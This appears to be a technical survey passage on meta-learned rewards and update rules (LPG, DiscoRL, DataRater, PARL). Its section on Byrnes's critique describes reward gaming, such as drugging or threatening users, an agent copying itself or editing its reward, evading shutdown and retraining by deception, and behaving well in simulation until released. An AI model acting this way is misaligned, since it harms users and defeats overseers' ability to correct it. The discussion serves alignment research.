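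The unroll length mattered most and largely determined which kind of solution the outer loop found. The correction seemed to help with shorter unrolls, but it made learning very slow with longer ones. Evolution strategies learned quickly but then drifted away from the good solution they had found. These results are less conclusive than those from the bandit because each setting had only three runs and no estimator can be unbiased when the task keeps changing.

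Vuorio and colleagues conclude that all the estimators they considered have severe drawbacks and that none is good enough to train complex meta-parameters over long lifetimes. Evolution strategies can be unstable. Backpropagation scales poorly to long unrolls and is biased without the correction, and the correction adds even more noise. Their experiments covered only two learning rates and one small network, so a reward network with thousands of weights would be a much harder case.

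### A value function for the outer loop

Even with the right data and derivatives, the outer loop can misjudge the result of an update. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, found a bias that arises when an actor-critic agent learns its own discount. The outer loop evaluates the policy with a fixed discount γ′, so after a reward $r$ and a move to state $s'$, it should use the estimate

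$$r + \gamma'\, V^{\gamma'}(s')$$

where $V^{\gamma'}$ predicts returns under γ′. But the agent has only trained a value function for its learned discount γ, so existing methods used $V^{\gamma}$ instead.

If γ is lower than γ′, the outer loop undervalues distant rewards. Suppose γ is 0.95 and γ′ is 0.99, and an action leads to a reward of 1 after 50 steps. This reward is worth about 0.61 with γ′ but only 0.08 with γ. The outer loop would therefore rank an immediate reward of 0.3 higher, although it is worth less under the objective. The outer loop then favors short-sighted policies and may keep γ low, which preserves the error.

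The solution is to add a second output to the value network and train it to predict returns under γ′. Bonnet and colleagues tested this on a chain task in which the best choice is rewarded only after a long delay, with γ initially set to 0.95. Both ordinary and bootstrapped meta-gradients solved the task when the network had the second output. Without it, neither method raised γ, and the agent settled on a short-sighted policy. In the game Snake, with γ initially set to 0.8, agents with and without the second output eventually reached the maximum score, but the agent with it raised γ faster and learned sooner.

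The low starting discounts in the chain experiment were chosen to make the bias visible, so the failure there doesn't show how often it happens with ordinary settings. But the second output adds very little computation, and the same reasoning applies to learned rewards. A value function trained on intrinsic reward doesn't estimate how much extrinsic reward is still to come, so the outer loop can't use it for that purpose. MODAC and the lifetime-reward method both avoid this problem by training a separate value function on extrinsic reward.

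## Learning whole update rules at scale (2020–2026)

In most of the agents described so far, a designer wrote the learning formula and the outer loop only changed its inputs, such as a reward or a discount. FRODO, by Xu and colleagues, replaced the return, but it kept the rest of the actor-critic update and started from scratch in every game. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) tried to learn the entire update rule, including what the agent should predict, and then use it in environments not used to train it.

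### Learned Policy Gradient

Their rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), trains an agent with two outputs. One is the policy. The other is a vector $y_\theta(s)$ of 30 positive numbers that add up to one, and the designers don't specify what it should predict. LPG is a recurrent network with weights η. It reads 20 steps of experience from last to first, and for every step it outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$. The agent then changes its parameters in the direction

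$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;-\; \alpha_y\,\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient with $\hat\pi$ in place of the return. The second moves the agent's prediction toward the target by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.

For each step, LPG receives the reward, the discount, whether the episode ended, the probability of the chosen action, and the agent's predictions for the current and next states. It never receives the observation or which action the agent chose, so the same rule can train an agent in a maze or a video game.

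Many training episodes lasted far longer than 20 steps. If the robot in the maze is 50 steps from the exit, the segment contains no reward, and only the prediction at its end can show whether the robot is heading toward the exit. Learning to make such predictions is hard because $\hat y$ has no direct effect on the policy. In an agent that stores its outputs in a table, $\hat y$ changes the prediction at one update, and LPG can use the new prediction only at the next. A meta-gradient through a single update would therefore give $\hat y$ no credit for the return, but Oh and colleagues unrolled five updates.

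LPG trained on 15 toy environments: ten grid worlds with objects to collect, and five chains in which the first action determines the final reward. It learned from 960 parallel lifetimes, totaling about 10 billion steps. The outer loop used A2C on the extrinsic reward, with a value function that LPG never received. Training was unstable without penalties on extreme outputs. It also needed a separate search for each environment's learning rate, because one rule can't suit two environments if its step size is too large for one and too small for the other.

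LPG beat A2C in most of the training environments. A variant that learned only $\hat\pi$ and used a standard value function for predictions did much worse than LPG and was not clearly better than A2C. Most of LPG's gain therefore came from learning what to predict.

To find out what the 30 numbers encoded, Oh and colleagues trained a small network to estimate true expected returns from them. At the agent's discount of 0.995, this network was almost as accurate as a standard value function. At lower discounts, it was more accurate than a network given only the standard value, so the learned predictions contained information about several horizons. The predictions also converged to nearly the same values from different random starts, although the method does not guarantee this.

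On Atari, LPG agents scored above the human level in 14 of the 57 games. They beat A2C in a few games, such as Tutankham, but did worse overall. LPG had never trained on an Atari game, though the team chose its final version and settings by their scores on Breakout and Boxing. LPG agents mastered more Atari games when the rule had trained on more toy environments, and the chains with delayed rewards helped the most.

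### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) followed this lead in DiscoRL, published in *Nature*, by training the rule on the difficult environments themselves. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's detailed summary, describes the agent's outputs. Besides its policy, the agent has one prediction vector for the state and another for each action, both without a fixed meaning. It also has two outputs whose meaning the designers did fix, an action value and an auxiliary prediction of the policy. The training works as follows:

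1. A large population of agents plays, each in its own environment.
2. A shared network, the meta-network, reads a short stretch of each agent's experience backward, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and the ends of episodes. It outputs a target for the policy and for both prediction vectors.
3. Each agent takes a gradient step toward its targets, and repeats this for a window of updates.
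4. The outer loop estimates how well the updated agents perform and backpropagates through the window to find how the meta-network should change.
5. The agents continue with the improved rule until their lifetimes end, and new, untrained agents replace them.

The replacements keep new agents in the population, so the rule has to work at the start of training as well as near the end. In *GREMLIN*, a small-scale rerun of the procedure, lifetimes lasted 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps (Gaspard, 2026).

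DiscoRL's policy target is a full set of action probabilities, whereas LPG outputs a single number for the action taken. Suppose the robot turns left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the target is 0.2 for left and 0.8 for right. With a step size of 0.1 and a separate score for each action, the update raises the score for "right" by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03 and lowers the score for "left" by the same amount, whichever way the robot turned. This update is zero when the policy matches the target.

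The meta-network is large for a learned rule, with 754,778 parameters according to Asystemoffields's *disco-103*, a PyTorch version of the released network. By the earlier formula for evolution strategies, reducing the noise in one estimate to the size of the gradient would take about 755,000 pairs of training runs. Backpropagation avoids this but requires heavy engineering. The team used mixed-mode differentiation (MixFlow-MG), repeated checkpointing and lower numerical precision, and moved parameters out of the processor's memory.

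Disco57, the update rule trained on the 57 Atari games, reached an interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the scores) of 13.86 on those games, where 1 is human level. That is higher than any earlier published rule. But the rule had learned from the same 57 games, so its results on other games are better evidence of a general algorithm. It beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and placed third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a very long dungeon game, without game-specific reward shaping.

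A second rule, Disco103, also trained on ProcGen and on the 30 3D tasks of DMLab-30. It matched Disco57 on Atari and beat it on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached the human level in Crafter, a survival game, and came close to the best known result in the puzzle game Sokoban, neither of which it had trained on. The team concludes that more, and more varied, environments produce a better rule. The comparison between the two rules doesn't isolate that effect, however, since Disco103 also used nearly twice the computation:

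| Rule | Training environments | Processors | Time | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPG | 15 toy tasks | 16 TPUv2 cores | 24 hours | 384 |
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | 1,024 TPUv3 cores | 64 hours | 65,536 |
| Disco103 | 103 games and 3D tasks | 2,048 TPUv3 cores | 60 hours | 122,880 |

The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three ordinary experiments on each game. That is a reasonable amount of experience for a research group that would otherwise run hundreds of experiments to develop an algorithm by hand.

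The learned predictions differ from value functions. They often spike shortly before a large reward, and they contain information about how random the policy will soon be. They also depend on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimate do. Changing a later prediction strongly changes the targets for earlier steps, so the rule has learned a form of bootstrapping.

### Tests of the finished rule

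Gaspard trained new agents with Disco103 on six tasks and compared them with DQN, a Q-learning agent from 2015. The Atari agents read the game's memory instead of the screen. GREMLIN's own rule learned from 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The scores are averages over five agents after 4 million steps:

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
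| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q\*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 did worse than DQN on four of the six. These agents were small and trained for a fiftieth of the longest lifetime in DiscoRL's training, so this doesn't contradict the *Nature* results. But a designer training a small network on little experience can't assume the learned rule is better. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), Disco103 also did worse than MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, on a navigation task with several agents.

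GREMLIN's rule outperformed its untrained starting point on these six tasks and on all 20 generated games in the test, including four it hadn't trained on. So even training on meaningless games can improve a learning rule in a general way. But the rule was trained only once, on less than one percent of the experience used to train Disco57, and it remains unclear whether more experience would make it competitive.

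In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) studied the memory that Disco103 carries from one update to the next. Luo multiplied all rewards in the game Catch by a constant. The rule worked well with constants from 0.001 to 1,000, but when Luo reset the memory after every update, it worked well only with constants of at least 1. The memory therefore helps the rule adjust to small rewards. Disco103 also recovered faster than DQN after the controls were reversed, but only because DQN was storing more old experience. With equal storage, DQN was slightly ahead.

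### Whether a separate reward is still needed

For a single policy update, a learned target and a learned reward are equivalent. If LPG outputs $\hat\pi_t$ at each step, training only on the intrinsic reward

$$r^{\text{in}}_t = \hat\pi_t - \gamma\,\hat\pi_{t+1}$$

gives the same policy update, because the discounted sum of these rewards from step $t$ onward is $\hat\pi_t$. With γ = 0.9 and targets of 0.5 and 0.2 for the last two steps, the rewards are 0.32 and 0.2, and 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.5. Any sequence of rewards can likewise be turned into targets by adding it up.

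LIRPG's reward network receives the state, so it can learn what is worth pursuing in a family of tasks, such as picking up a key. The meta-networks in LPG and DiscoRL learn how to update an agent from whatever reward they are given. They don't receive the observation, so they can't learn that a key is valuable, but this also lets them train agents in games with entirely different screens. A designer could combine the two approaches by giving the learned rule the sum of extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, but the experiments above don't test this.

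A separate reward could still help with exploration. Luo also tested Disco103 on DeepSea, a grid where the agent must take a long sequence of correct steps to find the reward. At a depth of 12, it solved the task in 12 of 15 runs, compared with 11 each for A2C and DQN. None of them was reliable at greater depths. Terminations also remain a separate problem, since LPG takes the discount and the ends of episodes as given, and neither LPG nor Disco103 produces options. Unlike a learned rule, which is itself the learning algorithm, a learned reward can be used with a different learning algorithm, as the lifetime experiments showed.

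A learned update rule is also much harder to interpret than a learned reward. With a reward network, a researcher can plot the reward for each square of a grid and see that it favors unvisited rooms. A target from DiscoRL depends on hundreds of predictions that have no assigned meaning, and Luo calls the rule's internal workings an uninspected black box. If the outer loop has found a rule that exploits a quirk of its training environments, nobody can find the quirk by reading the formula.

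Some searches produce readable rules. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for loss functions built from simple operations. Starting from scratch, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the standard way to train a value function by bootstrapping. Starting from DQN, it found two variants that resemble known corrections for overestimated Q-values.

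### Evolution, distillation and language models

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, by Alexander Goldie and four colleagues, compares several ways of finding such rules. One trains a neural network as the rule, with evolution strategies in most cases and meta-gradients for LPG. Another, distillation, trains a second network or a short mathematical formula to imitate the first network. In a third, the language model o3-mini proposes new algorithms as code, given the results of its earlier proposals.

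Language models needed by far the least experience, because the search evaluates tens of candidates instead of thousands, and they explained their proposals in plain text. When prompted to improve a component of PPO, o3-mini produced rules that did worse than the learned networks on the training tasks but best on new ones. This result is less impressive because the proposals stayed close to PPO, which already works on many tasks, and came with settings tuned for each environment.

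The language model, o3-mini, failed with OPEN, a learned optimizer with many unusual inputs, such as how many of the network's units have become inactive. The researchers couldn't use o3-mini for LPG at all, because no hand-written algorithm has a similar prediction vector to start from. They concluded that neural networks are practically the only option for rules with many inputs. That conclusion may already be out of date, because o3-mini dates from early 2025 and current models are much stronger.

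Distilling a rule into another network requires no new experience, because the second network can learn from artificial inputs. For LPG, this raised the average score on transfer from grid worlds to small versions of Atari games, but also made the results more variable. Distilling rules into formulas worked badly when the rules had more than a few inputs. Goldie and colleagues trained each rule only once and never compared evolution with meta-gradients on the same rule, so their study doesn't show which of the two is better.

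### DataRater

Several members of the DiscoRL team also applied meta-gradients to language models. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, trained a network to judge how useful each piece of text is for training. The network, with meta-parameters η, gives every text in a batch a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $w_i$ that add up to one. The inner loop trains a language model on the weighted batch, and the outer loop measures its prediction error $L$ on held-out text. For one plain gradient step,

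$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\sum_i w_i\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -\alpha\,\nabla L(\theta')\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's error on text $i$. A text gains weight if learning from it also reduces the error on the held-out text. LIRPG's meta-gradient contains the same kind of dot product, with actions in place of texts.

Calian and colleagues differentiated through two updates at a time, using eight language models of 400 million parameters each, which they periodically restarted. Unrolls of four or eight updates gave very similar results, but eight updates is a tiny part of a 30,000-update training run, so this comparison can't rule out short-horizon bias. The setting is easier than reinforcement learning because the model doesn't collect its own data, so the method needs no sampling correction.

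They then used the scores to discard the worst texts and trained new models on the rest. Discarding 75 percent worked best for the Pile, a large and loosely filtered collection, and 10 percent worked best for C4, which was already carefully filtered. Across three collections, four model sizes and seven measures, filtering improved 73 of 84 results. For models with 1 billion parameters, it reduced the computation needed to match training on unfiltered text by up to 46.6 percent, but it helped little on C4. Low-scoring texts included scanning errors, wrong character encodings and long lists of numbers.

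The savings account for scoring the data but not for training DataRater, which takes about 58 percent of the computation needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model. Even in the best case, DataRater therefore saves computation overall only if it is used for at least two such models. It also inherits any bias in the held-out text. With English collections, it gave low scores to text in other languages. In a fine-tuning experiment where the held-out text was conversation, it strongly favored forums and podcasts.

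### Learned weights and rewards for language models in 2026

Later work applies the method to units smaller than whole texts. In *MetaOPD* (2026), a small language model writes answers and is trained on a larger model's scores for each token. A second network sets each token's weight in the loss. To train this network, the program makes a trial update of the small model, measures the updated model's error on reference solutions, and differentiates back through the update, including the optimizer's running averages. The real update then treats the token weights as constants.

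*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns weights for pairs of answers in which people may have marked the wrong one as better. It avoids second derivatives by estimating the dot product from two evaluations of the loss:

$$d\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta) \approx \frac{\ell_i(\theta + \epsilon d) - \ell_i(\theta - \epsilon d)}{2\epsilon}$$

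Here $d$ is the gradient of the outer loss after the trial update. If $\ell = \theta^2$, $\theta = 3$, $d = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the central difference is $(9.1204 - 8.8804)/0.02 = 12$, which is exact. The calculation shifts only a small set of added weights, so it needs little extra memory.

*Retrievable Gradients* (2026) learns a model's starting weights and step sizes so that one update on a document, without any questions, prepares the model to answer questions about it. All three methods measure success after only one update, using the error on given text, which is far less noisy than a return.

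Learning the reward itself is rarer. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so in an experiment on writing tweets with positive sentiment. The inner loop trains a language model on a reward model's scores, while the outer loop adjusts the reward model to agree with human preferences between pairs of texts. This did substantially better than the standard procedure, which trains the reward model first and then freezes it. As the language model learns, it writes different texts, and a frozen reward model can't adapt to them.

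## Human feedback as the outer objective

Most of the outer loops described so far maximized a number that a program could compute, such as a game score. Nobody has such a number for a task like helping someone get fit, so the outer loop would have to rely on people's judgments. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposed an agent of this kind. Silver also worked on the 2018 meta-gradient method for learning discounts.

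### What Silver and Sutton propose

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience rather than from human text. They object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its consequences, because the agent then can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure the consequences themselves. For example, a grounded reward for a cake recipe would come from a person who ate the cake and reported how it tasted, rather than from an expert who rated the recipe.

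Different users want different things, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could compute the reward, a single number, from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback would adjust the network. They call this a two-level optimization, with user feedback as the top-level goal and grounded signals at the lower level. In a footnote, they add that one can view human feedback as the overall objective and the network's output as an intrinsic reward. In that case, feedback is the extrinsic reward and the network's weights are η.

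The proposal is only a few paragraphs long. It describes the network's inputs, its output and the purpose of each level, but includes no loss function, update rule or experiment, and doesn't mention meta-gradients. Silver and Sutton also don't say how a complaint becomes a number, or how long the agent should train before the outer loop evaluates the result. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a sympathetic blog post, asks which observations should become rewards and which signal should take priority when two conflict.

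Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can direct a large amount of autonomous learning. If a tracker takes a measurement every minute and the user gives one rating a week, the inner loop gets about 10,000 measurements per rating. But the outer loop gets only 52 ratings a year. The lifetime-reward experiments made 200,000 outer updates for each family of grid worlds. Combining ratings from many users would help, at least where users want similar things.

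### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, replied within weeks. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he defines the technical problem as knowing what code to write if you want an agent to pursue a particular goal. His argument has five steps:

1. A reward function can reward behavior that the designer didn't want. In one boat-racing game, an agent collected points by driving in circles instead of following the course.
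2. The agent chooses plans with its value function, which can be wrong about new situations. Rewards correct the value function only after the agent has acted. That is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward.
3. Designers deal with such failures by turning the agent off, changing the reward and training again. An agent that plans well enough will expect this and find ways around it, including deception.
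4. Such an agent has no default reason to care about people. Most humans have innate social drives, and the language models of 2025 got most of their behavior from human text, but an agent trained mainly on experience would have neither.
5. Choosing among reward functions doesn't help if every available one is dangerous.

In the last step, Byrnes criticizes the two-level proposal. Byrnes imagines the outer loop setting the weights of 100 measured signals, and calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit". A powerful agent rewarded for heart rate, sleep and steps could force the user to exercise, drug the user to sleep, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. If human feedback is the overall objective, the agent could get more of it by threatening the user.

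In a later post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The reward function can respond only to lies that someone detects, so the two penalties are the same, even though the first sounds much better. The same limit applies to an outer loop that relies on complaints.

### Whether corrections would come in time

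As a partial answer, Silver and Sutton argue in their essay that feedback can often correct a bad reward step by step. In their example, if an agent was maximizing paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other, and admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that much more research is needed.

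This answer does weaken the fifth step. Byrnes's examples describe an agent that pursues one reward to an extreme, but the proposed reward keeps changing. An agent that started nagging its user about exercise could lose the reward for nagging after the first complaint. A reward that would be dangerous in the long run can therefore do little harm before the outer loop replaces it.

The third step is more serious because correction works only while people notice the problem and the agent can't stop them from acting on it. Byrnes agrees that it works for today's agents and will keep working for a while. Silver and Sutton don't explain what would happen with an agent that could hide its behavior or block the correction, so the objection stands on this point. Byrnes predicts that such an agent would be indifferent to whether people live or die, but this prediction is untested and rests on reasoning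 about reward functions and on analogies with people.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X. In a speech that September, reported in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said that people and organizations who benefit from fear of AI are stoking it. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't address the argument about rewards.

Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, according to Fortune (2026). In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), he says that developing agents in simulations will help because researchers can watch how they treat others, including less intelligent agents. This would reveal many problems before an agent could do any damage. It would be less useful against the deception in Byrnes's third step, since an agent that recognized it was in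 a simulation could behave well until it left.

One reader of Byrnes's post argued that companies will have to solve the problem anyway, because an agent that games its reward won't become very capable. Byrnes answered with the example of an owner who tells an agent to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only after checking that the money has arrived. Such an agent could be highly profitable without caring about its owner, until it became able to seize the button. Commercial success therefore requires only results that the owner can check. Byrnes doesn't think the button would work for alignment research, because the agent would learn to produce convincing arguments whether or not they were correct.

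### PARL

Even if nobody manipulates the feedback, the outer loop has a statistical problem. People judge the current policy's behavior, so changing the reward changes the policy and therefore what they see. The usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback handles this by repeating a cycle in which the agent trains on the current reward, people compare pairs of its episodes, and the program fits the reward to their choices. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the need for comparisons of the current model's outputs as one of the two main challenges of preference data.

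Fresh comparisons keep the data up to date, but each fit still treats the data as fixed. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, included the missing effect by writing the whole process as a two-level problem:

$$\max_\eta\; G(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\tau_1 \sim \pi_{\theta^*(\eta)}}\big[\,y \log P_\eta + (1-y)\log(1-P_\eta)\big], \qquad \theta^*(\eta) = \arg\max_\theta J_\eta(\theta)$$

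The best policy for the learned reward produces two episodes, $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$, and $y$ is 1 if the judge prefers $\tau_0$ and 0 otherwise. The reward network assigns probability $P_\eta = \sigma(d)$ to the judge preferring $\tau_0$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $d$ is the total learned reward of $\tau_0$ minus that of $\tau_1$. If the totals are 2 and 1, $P_\eta$ is 0.73.

With $U$ for the quantity in brackets, the gradient is

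$$\nabla_\eta G = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,U\,\Big(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta \log p(\tau_0,\tau_1 \mid \theta^*) \;+\; \nabla_\eta U\Big]$$

The first term is a sampling correction that accounts for how η changes the episodes the judge sees. The usual procedure uses only the second term, which improves the predictions for the episodes at hand. The derivative of θ\* comes from the implicit formula, which contains an inverse Hessian. In practice, the A-PARL algorithm makes a limited number of policy updates and applies the formula to the resulting policy.

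Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T outer updates, so the reward approaches a stationary point. The proof assumes a unique best policy and exact derivatives. The implicit formula requires the Hessian of the expected return, but their printed formula for the Hessian holds the data fixed and so omits the term that DiCE restores.

A-PARL was tested on a simulated walker and on two robot-arm tasks, opening a door and pressing a button. A program stood in for the human judge. It compared episodes by their true reward, with some deliberate mistakes and short-sightedness to imitate people. Averaged over five runs, A-PARL performed almost as well as an agent trained on the true reward, and it needed up to 63 percent fewer samples than earlier methods. After 500,000 steps it could open the door, while PEBBLE, a standard method for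 learning from comparisons, got stuck.

These are good results for learning from a cooperative judge, but the outer objective has a flaw. It measures how well the reward network predicts the judge's choices rather than how much the judge likes the behavior. Suppose the judge always prefers that the maze robot turn right. The learned reward for turning right is η higher than for turning left, and an entropy bonus makes the robot turn right with probability σ(η). If both episodes in a pair go the same way, the judge has no preference, and the pair scores log 0.5, or −0.69. The average score peaks at −0.54 when η is about 1.2, but the robot then turns right only 77 percent of the time. With a much larger η, the robot would nearly always turn right, but nearly every pair would be a tie and the average score would fall back toward −0.69.

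In this example, the sampling correction prevents the robot from doing what the judge wants. Fitting the reward to a fixed set of comparisons would keep raising η. The strong results on the robot tasks suggest the effect was small there, but the experiments don't measure it. The general PARL framework allows other outer objectives, and a direct rating of each episode would avoid this flaw.

Later work has mostly tried to simplify the calculation. The method in *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses no second derivatives and outperformed PEBBLE on the walker and door tasks. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* describes tests on a walker and a running cheetah, with a budget of 500 comparisons and new comparisons every 20,000 steps. The judge is again a program that knows the true return, so these tests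 can't show what happens when an agent learns to influence a person's answers.

### Clicks in place of satisfaction

A more ordinary failure occurs when the feedback measures the wrong thing. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) notes that the true reward is usually hard to obtain in recommender systems, where the learner may see only some feedback on its actions. Suppose a news app wants satisfied readers but its outer loop counts clicks. Each time, it shows one of two kinds of article:

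| Article | Chance of a click | Chance the reader is satisfied | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 minute |
| Informative | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5 minutes |

The app shows the sensational article with probability σ(θ), starting at θ = 0. Its policy trains only on an intrinsic reward of η times the reading time, with η starting at 0. With a step size of 1, the average policy update gives

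$$\theta' = 0.25 \times (1 - 5)\,\eta = -\eta$$

Raising η therefore makes the informative article more likely. The click rate is 0.4 + 0.2σ(θ′), and its derivative with respect to θ′ is 0.05 at θ′ = 0, so the meta-gradient is −0.05. The outer loop makes η negative, and the app's internal reward starts to penalize articles that people spend time reading. If the outer loop measured satisfaction instead, the derivative would be −0.15 and the meta-gradient +0.15, so η would rise.

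Suppose this continues until η is −1 and the app shows the sensational article 90 percent of the time. The click rate has risen from 0.50 to 0.58, and the share of satisfied readers has fallen from 0.50 to 0.26. The outer loop measures only clicks, so by its measure training is going well. The same calculation applies to Byrnes's example of threats. If threatening users raises the ratings they give, and the agent tries it, the meta-gradient favors any intrinsic reward that makes threats more likely.

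If the company then stops collecting clicks, η stays at −1. The app can still measure reading time, so the inner loop can continue without feedback. Its next average update adds 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 to θ, which raises the probability of the sensational article to 93 percent. If the inner loop stops too, the probability stays at 90 percent. Deleting the policy wouldn't help either, since a new policy trained on the same reward would learn the same preference. The lifetime experiments showed that a learned reward can train new agents.

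The company could instead switch the outer objective to satisfaction, as Silver and Sutton's argument about gradual correction suggests. The meta-gradient would have the right sign but be only about 0.014. That is a tenth of what it would have been at the start, because the app now rarely shows the informative article. The inner loop would also keep pushing the policy the wrong way until η rose above zero. None of the experiments above tests such a late correction with human feedback, or what the agent does once the feedback stops.
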